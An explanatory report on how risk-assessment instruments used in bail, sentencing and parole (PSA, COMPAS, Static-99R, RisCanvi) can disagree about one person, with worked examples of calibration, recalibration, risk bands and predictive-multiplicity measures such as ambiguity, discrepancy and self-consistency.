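# Presenting disagreement among several risk-assessment models to judges and other decision-makers

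## Risk scores in bail and sentencing and the ways they can disagree

Courts, probation departments and parole authorities in many countries use statistical risk instruments to estimate how likely a person is to offend again or miss a court date. A risk instrument is a fixed procedure, from a points checklist to a machine-learning model, that turns facts about a person into a risk score. Judges may consult the score when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing or parole. Several instruments exist for most of these purposes, and two sound ones can give the same person different scores. There is little research on how to present such a conflict to a judge. Most experiments with conflicting models have used lay participants, and most studies of judges have used a single score.

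### What goes in and what comes out

A clerk can look up most of the inputs to a risk score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine inputs for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American instrument for people awaiting trial. They cover age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, past convictions of various kinds, missed court dates and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Other instruments add an interview about work, schooling and family.

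Developers usually set each input's weight by fitting a model to past cases with known outcomes. For the PSA, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures assembled 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 US jurisdictions. Only about half were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, because in the others the person had stayed in jail or the data had gaps.

Suppose a 21-year-old man is arrested for shoplifting while an earlier charge is pending, and he has no convictions or missed court dates. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him 5 points towards a new arrest, 2 for his age and 3 for the pending charge, which convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. His age does not count towards missing court, and the pending charge adds only 1 point, which converts to a 2. He also gets 1 point towards a violent arrest, below the 4 needed to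 put a "violence flag" on his report.

Most instruments are similarly simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most instruments now in use rely on older statistical methods. They could identify only one deployed system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Three other instruments come up often in research on the subject:

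- COMPAS is a commercial product that gives scores from 1 to 10 for general reoffending, violence and missed court dates. Its maker keeps the exact inputs secret, so R Street Institute (2023) could list them only by category, such as criminal history, substance use and living situation.
- Static-99R adds up ten items on age, relationships and criminal history to estimate whether a man with a sexual offence on his record will commit another.
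- RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009, turns 43 items into a low, medium or high level of risk.

### Where the score enters a decision

At a bail hearing, the score is usually looked up in a table first. Places that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) must write a "release conditions matrix", a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) advises never including detention or money bail in the matrix. Practice with other instruments varies, and a high score can lead to detention or to a hearing before a judge. According to Media Mobilizing Project, a campaign group that surveyed American pretrial tools, the judge often sees only a label such as "moderate", not the score.

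At sentencing, the score tends to appear in a report on the defendant. The file on Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to charges from a 2013 shooting in Wisconsin, included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on every dimension, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*. Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument also calculates a risk score, but the judge sees a small text box instead. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that the box reads "Additional Information" for a defendant at low or high risk and "NA" for one in the middle, so a judge who reads "Additional Information" cannot tell from the box whether the risk is low or high.

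In parole cases, judges often receive the score through prison staff. In Catalonia, psychologists, social workers and others enter their findings into RisCanvi, and about a hundred "validators" then decide whether the resulting risk level fits the person. The same process informs decisions on short leaves and transfers between prisons, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

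### The basic measures

A risk score is an instrument's output for one person. It may be a number of points, such as the shoplifter's 5, or an estimated probability that a specific outcome will occur within a set time, such as a 41% chance of a new arrest within two years.

A risk band is a label attached to a range of scores. On the COMPAS scale for missed court dates, 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, according to Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009). The same label can mean different levels of risk on different instruments. Lansing's *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (2012) followed 16,303 people on probation for two years and found new arrests among 16.9% of the low band, 32.7% of the medium and 53.8% of the high. In the top band of the US federal pretrial instrument, fewer than 20% are charged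 with a new offence before trial, according to The Appeal. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, which is part of why the labels are hard to compare. Some categories differ by type of offence rather than level of risk. In the California parole regulation reproduced in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), categories 3, 4 and 5 stand for a high risk of drug, property and violent offences respectively.

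The threshold is the score above which a person counts as high risk or a stricter measure applies. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that Spanish prisons decide on temporary leave with the help of a table in which "high" begins at 40%. Statistics alone cannot determine where the threshold should be. Lowering it flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more of those who will not. Antonio Andrés-Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, told Euronews (2024) that the officials in charge can shift the balance between missing people who will reoffend and flagging people who will not.

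The base rate is the share of a whole group that has the outcome, and it depends heavily on which outcome is counted. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that 39% of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons ended in a new prison term for a crime committed within five years. In *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, Hanson, Lee and Thornton (2022) cite an average sexual reoffending rate of 4.2% across 13 recent studies. The Spanish leave table shows how a base rate can mislead. Its designers drew a third of their sample from prisoners who had absconded on leave and a third from prisoners who had come back, so half of those with a leave on record had absconded. A score of 40% built on such a sample need not mean that 40 in 100 prisoners with that score would abscond.

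A risk assessment is calibrated when its predicted rates match the observed rates. For example, of 100 people scored at 30%, about 30 should have the outcome. An instrument can be calibrated overall but not for a subgroup. Lansing found that expected and actual arrest rates were close across all ten COMPAS scores, but the instrument substantially overestimated the risk of people from their mid-forties on.

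The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. New York's COMPAS scale reached 0.71, so in roughly 71 of 100 such pairs the person with the new arrest had the higher score. Studies of six pretrial instruments, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, range from 0.64 to 0.73. Halving every score an instrument gives would not change its AUC, because the order of people would stay the same, but it would ruin the instrument's calibration. Two instruments with an AUC of 0.70 can therefore give very different percentages for the same person. They can also rank that person differently, because their errors differ.

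### One defendant, three scores

Suppose three instruments estimate the chance that one defendant will be arrested again within two years. Instrument A gives 28%, instrument B 41% and instrument C 55%. The court's threshold for stricter release conditions is 40%, which two of the three scores exceed.

B and C differ by 14 points but both lead to stricter conditions, while A and B differ by 13 points and lead to different recommendations. The size of the gap between two scores therefore doesn't determine whether they conflict in practice. B's position, one point over the cutoff, matters more here than C's high score.

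The instruments can give the same defendant different scores without any of them being wrong, because calibration is a property of groups and each instrument puts the defendant in a different group. Suppose A looks only at convictions, and 28 in 100 people with a record as short as this defendant's have a new arrest. C also counts age and unstable housing, and among people who resemble the defendant on all of those inputs, 55 in 100 have a new arrest.

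### Four kinds of disagreement

The word "disagreement" covers several situations that call for different responses.

Scores for different outcomes can differ without conflicting. The shoplifter has a 4 for new arrest and a 2 for missing court, and he may well be more likely than most to be arrested again yet still attend every hearing. The remedies differ too, since a text-message reminder may help with a forgotten court date but does little to prevent theft. The PSA's rules therefore require courts to report its three results separately and forbid merging them. RisCanvi also scores five risks separately, including violence towards other prisoners, self-harm and failure to return from leave.

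**Different instruments for one outcome.** Several instruments can estimate the same outcome, as with the defendant who has scores of 28%, 41% and 55%. Static-99R and Static-2002R are a real example. Both estimate sexual reoffending by adult men from age and criminal history. Hanson and colleagues describe them as similarly accurate, and each adds some information that the other lacks. Their points are not interchangeable, since a total of 6 falls in the top band, "well above average", on Static-99R but one band lower on Static-2002R. To get one figure per man, Hanson and colleagues converted both totals to a common scale before averaging them.

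**Competing models trained on the same data.** A developer can use one set of records to train many models that predict the same outcome with nearly equal overall accuracy. These are called competing models, and the full set of them is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. The developer chooses how large a difference in accuracy to allow. If the best model is wrong in 24% of cases and the developer allows one percentage point more, the set includes every model that is wrong in 25% of cases or fewer.

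Two equally accurate models can still disagree about many individuals. If each misclassifies 25 people out of 100, they may misclassify the same 25 and never disagree, or misclassify entirely different people and disagree about 50. The existence of competing models that give the same person conflicting predictions is called predictive multiplicity. Singh and Castillo built 78 competing models from the Catalan prison records and found that they mostly agreed about individuals, even though they weighted the inputs quite differently. In ordinary practice, nobody in court would learn of such a conflict, because the developer picks one model and doesn't release the others.

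Successive versions of one model can disagree about the same person, because instruments change while people are still serving their sentences. RisCanvi was in its third version when AlgorithmWatch wrote about it, and its managers had moved the cut-offs between risk bands along the way. In February 2025 Ara reported that the Catalan justice department was working on a further update. If the threshold for the high band rises from 40% to 45%, a prisoner whose probability stays at 41% drops out of that band. Singh and Castillo point out that someone who has made progress may also see no benefit from it if the new model gives less weight to the things that improved. In *Author Q&A with Sharon Kelley* (2019), the lead researcher of a 2017 survey of people who assess sexual reoffending risk says that some still used older instruments, with outdated tables of reoffending rates.

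When a judge overrides a score, the override does not count as another prediction alongside 28%, 41% and 55%. The judge may know facts that no input records, or may be reacting to the defendant's manner, which could be worthless as evidence. The judge may also accept the prediction entirely and decide on other grounds, such as deterrence or retribution. This distinction matters in Catalonia, where prison staff can lower a RisCanvi level if they give reasons. Singh and Castillo cite reports of several cases in which staff had done so and prosecutors then used the original high score to oppose release. Those files held two risk levels, one produced by RisCanvi and one set by staff.

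### Where more than one score already reaches the decision-maker

Courts are most likely to see conflicting risk scores in evaluations of people convicted of sexual offences. Many US states can detain a person indefinitely after their prison sentence ends if a court finds that they are likely to commit further sexual violence, and psychologists who testify in these cases often rely on specialised instruments. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, by Miller, Kimonis and colleagues, examines three that evaluators frequently use: Static-99, the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool-Revised and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised.

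Still, three scores in one report may measure different things. The psychopathy checklist measures personality, and evaluators use it as evidence of mental disorder as well as of risk. Many evaluators also use an instrument for treatment needs, most often STABLE-2007. For the part of the assessment based on a man's history, evaluators have commonly used a single instrument, according to Safer Society's *Using Multiple Actuarial Instruments to Assess Sexual Recidivism Risk* (2022), a summary of a talk in which the psychologist David Thornton argues for using several. So courts in these cases probably see two scores for the same outcome sometimes, but it would be wrong to assume that this is routine.

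Judges can also hear two experts give different percentages for the same score on the same instrument. The Static-99R manual lists different reoffending rates for the same total, depending on the comparison group and the number of years considered. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to report the rates that convey the lowest risk.

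Risk scores can also disagree in probation. Most New York probation departments outside New York City used specialised assessments alongside COMPAS, such as those for young people or substance abuse. Lansing recommended adding one for drink-driving, because COMPAS substantially overestimated the chance of a new arrest for some people convicted of traffic offences. An officer who followed that advice would sometimes have a high general score and a low specialised score for the same driver.

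Before trial, by contrast, a US jurisdiction typically adopts one instrument, and the judge sees only that instrument's result. Media Mobilizing Project could establish the scoring method of 267 jurisdictions. Of these, 68% used an instrument that combines missed court dates and new arrests into one score, and 29% used one that scores them separately. In most of these jurisdictions, the judge would see a single number or the word "moderate" instead of the shoplifter's separate scores of 4 and 2.

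## Checking that two instruments are answering the same question

When two scores in a file seem to disagree, the first step is to check whether they really do. Two scores can contradict each other only if they concern the same outcome, over the same period, and refer to the same kind of population. Their bands must also mean the same thing, and whoever did the scoring must have used the same, correct facts. A mismatch on any of these points can look like a disagreement about the person.

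### Outcome and follow-up period

Some pairs of outcomes are easier to confuse than an arrest and a missed court date. US federal prisons score people for both general and violent reoffending. In the Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, 40 points on the men's general scale is "medium" and 31 points on the men's violent scale is "high". One prisoner could get both results. He can't be more likely to commit a violent offence than to commit any offence, so if both scales are calibrated over the same period, the probability behind his "high" is no greater than the probability behind his "medium".

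The definition of reoffending can vary even within one instrument. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), an official guide for evaluators, lists eight samples behind some of Static-99R's statistics. Reoffending includes new charges in four of them but only convictions in the other four.

A longer follow-up period can nearly double a percentage by itself. In the workbook's main table, a man with a Static-99R score of 4 has a 9.2% chance of a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years, 13.9% within ten and 17.2% within twenty. An expert who quotes the five-year figure and one who quotes the twenty-year figure are giving the same assessment of the man over different periods.

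Evaluators used to convert five-year rates to lifetime rates by doubling them, which can overestimate the risk for high scores. A score of 9 has a five-year rate of 39.5%, which doubles to 79%, but its projected 20-year rate is 60.9%. Helmus and colleagues instead start from the risk in the first year after release, reduce its odds by a constant proportion each year, and accumulate the results over 20 years. The same calculation works for rates from other instruments, so it can put two instruments' rates on the same timescale. The starting point of that timescale also matters. A man who has lived in the community for ten years without a new sexual offence has a lower risk than his score at release implied, although the score hasn't changed.

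### Reference population and recalibration

Static-99R has one table of reoffending rates for routine samples and another for groups already selected as high in risk and treatment needs. A score of 4 corresponds to a five-year reoffending rate of 9.2% in the first table and 17.3% in the second. The 20-year rate in the routine table is also close to 17.3%, so comparing figures from different tables and time periods can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Helmus and colleagues recommend the routine table for most cases and the other for men who have an unusual number of risk factors that Static-99R leaves out.

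Choosing the wrong table distorts the estimate more than using an old one. According to *Can Evaluators Be Confident in the Relative Risk Differences Implied by Static-99R*, an update lowered the routine five-year rate for a score of 2 from 5.6% to 4.6%, while the high-risk table gives 11.3%.

If no published table fits the local population, an agency can recalibrate the instrument, which means adjusting it to the local base rate. The usual shortcut uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, the defendant with scores of 28%, 41% and 55% for a new arrest within two years got the 55% from instrument C. Suppose the developers of instrument C used a population with a base rate of 40%, and the local base rate is 21.6%.

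- The odds for the original population are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. The local odds are 0.216 / 0.784, or 0.28, which is 0.41 times as high.
- The defendant's odds on C are 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 0.41 gives 0.51.
- Odds of 0.51 correspond to a probability of 0.51 / 1.51, or about 34%.

Instrument C's estimate is now below the court's 40% threshold. If A's 28% already fits the local population, the gap between the two has shrunk from 27 percentage points to 6.

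The shortcut assumes that reoffenders have much the same inputs in both places, that non-reoffenders do too, and that only the proportions of the two groups differ. This assumption may be false. For example, if the local rate is low because the court mostly sees people with short records, C already gives those people low scores, and the correction would count their short records twice. An agency with its own outcome data can avoid relying on the assumption by comparing predicted and observed rates at each score. Either way, recalibration changes the percentages but not how people rank.

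### What the bands mean

The risk band for a given score can change. The *Revised Static-99 Coding Form* (2010) labels a Static-99R score of 1 "low", but the developers now call it "average". Agencies also add their own labels. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Sex Offender Risk Assessment Methodology* puts scores of 6 or more in "Level III: High", while the developers' Level III covers scores of 1 to 3 and means "average".

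The remedy is to look at the numbers behind the label, which come in three main forms. A percentile gives a person's rank, so a man at the 80th percentile scores higher than roughly 80% of comparable men. A risk ratio compares the reoffending rate at his score with the rate at the middle score. The absolute rate is the share of people with his score who have the outcome within a stated time.

Suppose a man scores 4 on both Static-99R and Static-2002R, and a treatment service sorts people into low, moderate and high. For services with three tiers, Helmus and colleagues recommend merging the top two of the developers' five levels into one tier and the bottom two into another. He would then be "high" on one instrument and "moderate" on the other.

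| | Static-99R | Static-2002R |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 4 |
| Developers' band | Above average | Average |
| Service's tier | High | Moderate |
| Percentile | 80th | 64th |
| Risk ratio | 1.94 | 1.38 |
| New sexual offence within 5 years | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| New sexual offence within 20 years (projected) | 17.2% | 18.0% |

On either instrument, nine or ten of every 100 men with this score would face a new charge or conviction within five years. The "moderate" result has the slightly higher rate.

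The two rates match slightly more closely than they should, because they come from different samples. About 6.7% of the 7,244 men behind the Static-99R figure reoffended within five years, against 11% of the 1,964 men behind the Static-2002R figure. Static-99R's rates are also newer. Its older rates for scores of 2 and 6 imply about 11% for a score of 4, which would again give the "high" result the higher rate, by about one percentage point. The two instruments' percentiles differ even though both sets come from the same four Canadian samples. So if the service has places for the highest-scoring quarter of men, the instruments disagree about whether he gets one, but they give a court almost the same estimate of how likely he is to reoffend.

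### The facts behind the score

Two people can score the same file differently. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, estimated a typical scoring error of 0.88 points for BARR-2002R, a measure of general reoffending made from some of Static-2002R's items and scored from -2 to 8. On Static-99R, a one-point error from 3 to 4 moves a man from "average" to "above average" and raises his five-year rate from 6.5% to 9.2%.

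Age causes larger jumps in the score. The 2010 coding form subtracts one point from a man who is 40 to 59 at release and three from a man who is 60 or older. Two evaluators who assume release dates on either side of his sixtieth birthday would give the same man scores two points apart, such as 4 and 2, and a score of 2 has half the five-year rate of a 4.

*Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (Helmus, Thornton and colleagues, 2011) explains that the developers introduced these age weights because the original scales overestimated reoffending by older men. An old Static-99 result and a new Static-99R result for a man of 65 may therefore differ only because the first is out of date. The Government of Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* advise against using the 2009 Static-99 rates for anyone aged 60 or over at release.

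### Early comparisons and the five-level system

Researchers documented conflicts between instruments long before anyone tried to standardise the risk bands. Barbaree, Langton and Peacock (2006), in *Different Actuarial Risk Measures Produce Different Risk Rankings for Sexual Offenders*, scored the files of men at a medium-security prison in Ontario on five instruments. On average, a man's percentile varied by nearly 50 points across the instruments. Fifty-five per cent of the men were rated high risk by at least one instrument, but only 3% were rated high risk by all five, and only 4% were rated low risk by all five.

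In this study, "high" meant the top quarter on each instrument, according to *A Principled Approach to the Construction of Risk Assessment Categories* (Kroner, Morrison and Lowder, 2020). If all five instruments had ranked the men identically, 25% would have been in the top quarter on at least one instrument, and the same 25% on all five. If the rankings had been unrelated, 76% would have been in the top quarter on at least one and almost nobody on all five. The actual figures were 55% and 3%, which are closer to what unrelated rankings would produce. Because the study compared ranks, neither base rates nor the wording of the bands can explain the disagreement. Differences in the outcomes the instruments predict might explain some of it, since at least one of the five, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, belongs to a family of instruments for violent reoffending in general.

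Jung, Pham and Ennis (2013) compared the risk bands assigned by four sex offender risk assessment instruments at a forensic psychiatric facility. Blais and colleagues report that agreement between pairs of instruments ranged from 23.2% to 71.4%, with a median of 46.7%. Some pairs were compared using data on fewer than 100 people. Each instrument also had its own bands, so these figures mix differences in labelling with differences in assessed risk.

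The Council of State Governments Justice Center, an American policy organisation, tried to remove the labelling problem with Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues (2017), in *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System*. The idea was that a level should mean the same thing whichever instrument produced it. The system defines each level by the chance of any reoffending within two years:

- Level I is under 5%.
- Level II is 5% to just under 30%.
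- Level III is 30% to 49%.
- Level IV is 50% to 84%.
- Level V is 85% or more.

Each level also has a recommended response and a description of the person's "criminogenic needs", meaning treatable problems linked to offending, such as substance abuse. For Level III, the recommended response includes 100 to 200 hours of treatment.

These definitions did not transfer easily to sexual reoffending, which is much rarer. For Static-99R, the developers centred Level III on the median score and made it wide enough to hold about half of their sample. Level I covers men whose expected rate of sexual offending over five years is no higher than that of people with a criminal record but no past sexual offence, which is about 2%. Nobody was close to certain to reoffend, so the developers dropped Level V and split Level IV into IVa and IVb.

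Another instrument, the Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offense Version (VRS-SO), uses the same five level names but sets the boundaries by percentile rank. Its Level I is the lowest 5% of scores, Level III is roughly the middle half, and Level IVb is the highest 5%.

The system standardises the names and the rough shape of the scale, but not the probabilities. Level III means a 30% to 49% chance of any offence within two years in the original system, but a 3.2% to 6.5% chance of a sexual offence within five years on Static-99R. For BARR-2002R, Blais and colleagues centred the average level on a two-year rate of 21.6%, based on 16,782 men under community supervision in Ontario. They also report that Static-99R and Static-2002R agreed more often under the common levels than under the old bands, which is plausible because the two scales are so similar.

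*Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) describes an outpatient clinic where the move to the new levels shifted 45% of the people assessed from the lowest of five bands to Level III, although their scores had not changed.

### Static-99R against the VRS-SO

Hogan and Olver then tested whether two instruments that had adopted the common levels would put the same person at the same level. The items in Static-99R are all static, meaning they are facts about a man's history and age that treatment cannot change. The VRS-SO has 7 static items and 17 dynamic ones, which cover problems that can change. The test was demanding because the main comparison was between Static-99R and the dynamic items alone, scored before treatment.

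The sample was 1,404 men in prison treatment programmes in Canada and New Zealand. Staff scored one of the four groups during treatment, and researchers scored the other three from files. The table shows how many men fell into each combination of levels.

| VRS-SO dynamic level | Static-99R: I | II | III | IVa | IVb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 11 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| II | 12 | 46 | 66 | 27 | 6 |
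| III | 27 | 121 | 233 | 163 | 119 |
| IVa | 2 | 20 | 87 | 113 | 136 |
| IVb | 1 | 5 | 20 | 56 | 100 |

The two instruments put 494 men, or 35.2%, at the same level. Their ratings differed by one level for another 46.4% and by two or more levels for 18.4%. For two men, one instrument gave the lowest level and the other gave the highest.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because even two unrelated scales would sometimes agree. Weighted kappa corrects for this and counts large gaps more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In this sample, the two instruments' levels were 0.85 steps apart on average, compared with 1.15 steps if the instruments had been unrelated. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of those two numbers, which comes to 0.266. The instruments were therefore about 27% closer together than expected by chance, which by convention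 counts as "fair" agreement.

Part of the disagreement comes from the reference population. Static-99R put 26% of these men in its top level, although fewer than 8% of men in routine Canadian samples score that high. The VRS-SO's dynamic items put 13% in the top level. Even if both instruments had ranked all 1,404 men in the same order, the different sizes of their levels would have put 29% of the men in different levels, but never more than one level apart. The sizes of the levels therefore can't account for the 258 men who were two or more levels apart.

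The difference between static and dynamic items probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. When Hogan and Olver compared the VRS-SO's own static and dynamic parts, which have the same developers and rules for setting levels, agreement was only 38.3% and kappa 0.231. Men at Level III on Static-99R had dynamic scores from 2.7 to 51, almost the full range of the scale, so some had one treatable problem and others had all seventeen. But kappa was still only 0.321 between Static-99R and the VRS-SO's static items, so two static scales can also differ a good deal. Scoring errors must account for some of that difference, but the study doesn't give a figure.

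The study also does not report which men reoffended, so it cannot show which instrument was more accurate when the two disagreed. The result may not hold in other fields, although Hogan and Olver cite a comparison involving a general risk measure that found a similar 36.6% agreement on the five levels.

### Disagreement that survives the checks

Some conflicts remain even when both scores refer to the same outcome, period and population, the bands have been replaced with percentages, and the scoring has been checked. These conflicts come from differences in which factors the instruments count and how heavily they weight them. Barbaree and colleagues traced much of the disagreement among their five instruments to the way each one represents antisocial behaviour and sexual deviance. A man with a long record of theft and assault but little sign of deviant interests will rank higher on an instrument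 that emphasises antisocial behaviour than on one that emphasises sexual deviance. Competing models trained on one dataset pass most of these checks automatically, so their conflicts also come from differences in factors and weights.

This kind of disagreement can be informative. Hogan and Olver cite research in which men with similar Static-99R scores reoffended at different rates depending on whether they had changed during treatment, which a static scale cannot measure.

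When two instruments disagree, the higher score doesn't always indicate greater risk. *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011) reports that, among men with the same results on the other scales, those with high scores on the RRASOR, a brief older scale, were less likely to commit a violent offence or an offence of any kind. Whether to average two scores therefore depends on whether they measure the same thing.

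For the defendant with the bail scores, A's 28% and C's recalibrated 34% still differ, partly because only C counts his unstable housing. If he has found a permanent home since the interview, C's score is out of date and needs to be redone. If he hasn't, the instruments disagree about him, and the checks don't determine which estimate the court should use.

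## Measuring how often equally accurate models conflict

A developer can train hundreds of competing models on the same records and count how often they conflict. Researchers have proposed several ways to count, and the same models can appear to conflict rarely by one measure and often by another.

### Which models count as competing

Let L(h) be the error rate of a model h, meaning the share of people in a dataset whom it misclassifies. The developer picks a class of models, such as all points checklists with whole-number weights, and finds the most accurate one, h*. For a chosen tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model h in the class that satisfies

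L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε.

The set therefore depends on the dataset, the class of models and the tolerance. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) advise a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model will do best on new people. A model that is slightly more accurate than the others on past records may not be more accurate on new people.

Suppose five models estimate the chance of a new arrest within two years for five defendants, and the threshold for high risk is 40%.

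| Defendant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Models at 40% or more | New arrest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12% | 15% | 10% | 18% | 14% | 0 | No |
| Q | 31% | 44% | 28% | 35% | 33% | 1 | No |
| R | 43% | 47% | 36% | 52% | 38% | 3 | Yes |
| S | 42% | 37% | 33% | 45% | 30% | 2 | No |
| T | 71% | 66% | 75% | 80% | 69% | 5 | Yes |

Each model is wrong about exactly one defendant. Model 2 is wrong about Q, models 3 and 5 about R, and models 1 and 4 about S. All five have an error rate of 20%, so they would be competing models even with a tolerance of zero.

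### Four measures

Marx and colleagues introduced two measures, ambiguity and discrepancy. Both start from the model that the developer would normally deploy, here Model 1.

Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model would reverse the prediction. For each of Q, R and S, at least one competing model reverses Model 1's prediction, so ambiguity is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced Model 1 with a single competing model. Model 4 makes the same predictions as Model 1, while Models 2, 3 and 5 each reverse two of the five predictions, so discrepancy is 40%. Discrepancy can't be larger than ambiguity, and is often much smaller, because different models may reverse the predictions for different people.

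Discrepancy also has an upper bound of 2L(h₀) + ε, where h₀ is the deployed model. Two models can give a person conflicting predictions only if one of them is wrong, so the conflicts can't outnumber the two models' combined errors. In the example, the bound is 2 × 20%, or 40%, and the models reach it.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines a person's viable prediction range as the span from the lowest to the highest estimate that any competing model gives them. R's range is 36% to 52% and T's is 66% to 80%. The two are almost equally wide, but only R's crosses the threshold.

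Watson-Daniels and colleagues also adapted ambiguity and discrepancy to probabilities. They count a conflict whenever an estimate differs from the deployed model's by at least a chosen amount. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, ambiguity in the example drops to 40%. Q and S still count because Model 2's estimate for Q is 13 points higher than Model 1's, and Model 5's estimate for S is 12 points lower. R no longer counts, even though two models would reclassify R as low risk, because no estimate is more than 9 points from Model 1's 43%.

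Self-consistency comes from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. It is the probability that two models drawn at random from a set give a person the same prediction. If B₀ of the B models predict low risk and B₁ predict high risk, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

For R, three models predict high risk and two predict low, so self-consistency is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. It is also 0.4 for S, 0.6 for Q, and 1 for P and T, which makes the average 0.68. With many models, an even split gives about 0.5, so a person with a score near 0.5 could have received either prediction depending on which model the developer happened to pick. The formula doesn't use the actual outcome, so T's self-consistency would still be 1 if all five models had been wrong about T.

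### COMPAS and pretrial records

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight American datasets. Two come from the COMPAS records that the news organisation ProPublica analysed in 2016, and two cover people awaiting trial, one for new arrests and one for missed court dates. The other four follow people released from prison in 1994. The models were all linear, meaning they add up weighted inputs as a points checklist does.

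To measure ambiguity, a program took each person in the records and searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed the deployed model's prediction for that person. If the model it found had an error rate within the tolerance, the person counted as ambiguous.

The best linear model for predicting new arrests in the COMPAS data misclassified 32.7% of the 5,380 training records. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

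The model that produced the 17% discrepancy on the training records also reversed 15.1% of predictions for people the researchers set aside for testing. It misclassified 34.5% of these people, compared with 33.4% for the best model.

A second criterion didn't settle the choice of model either. Marx and colleagues looked for the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, and 102 models were also within 1% of the best on that criterion.

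Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied how much a person's estimated probability can vary among models that fit the data about equally well. For each person, they trained models that had to give an estimate at least as extreme as a target, with targets from 1% to 99%, and kept those that fitted nearly as well as the best model. On the COMPAS data for new arrests, at least one of these models changed the estimate by 20 percentage points or more for 51.4% of people. No single model did so for more than 5.4% of people, so switching to any one of them would leave most estimates within 20 percentage points of where they were.

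People with unusual combinations of inputs were more exposed, as were those whose estimate was near 50%. Exposure also varied by ethnic group, but the direction differed between studies. For new arrests, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found ambiguity of 98% among Hispanic people, 49% among white people and 39% among African Americans. For violent arrests, Marx and colleagues found 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people. The two studies used different outcomes and different definitions of a conflict, so a developer can't infer from either which group a new instrument will affect most.

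Cooper and colleagues studied another source of conflict, which people happen to be in the training data. For each of ten divisions of the COMPAS data into training and test sets, they drew 101 random samples from the training records, with repeats allowed, and trained a random forest on each sample. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning the models split roughly 82 to 19 or more evenly. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5. The pattern was almost identical across racial groups. But Cooper and colleagues did not discard the less accurate models, so some of the conflict may involve models a developer would have rejected.

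### The RisCanvi models

Singh and Castillo used the records of RisCanvi, an instrument in daily use. They first had to establish who had reoffended. This was difficult because courts can be slow, so a person may leave prison and later return for a crime that predates the first sentence. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the legal definition of reoffending, and researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of its output and explained the mistakes until they found none. The resulting dataset covers 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and is about 17 times as large as the one used to build the current RisCanvi.

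The training data consisted of 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, plus 1,958 releases from 2015 to 2018 that had already ended in reoffending. The data excluded people from those later years who had not reoffended, because in 2019 it was too early to know whether they would stay out of prison for five years. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders. The test set was all 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended within five years.

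The models were points checklists built from RisCanvi's 43 items. No weight could be negative, so a worse answer on an item never lowered the score, and progress in prison never raised it. A solver ran ten times from different random starting points. Each run first looked for a model with a low error rate, giving reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight. It then searched the models within 1% of the best error rate for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Singh and Castillo kept all 78 models that came close to the best on this fairness measure.

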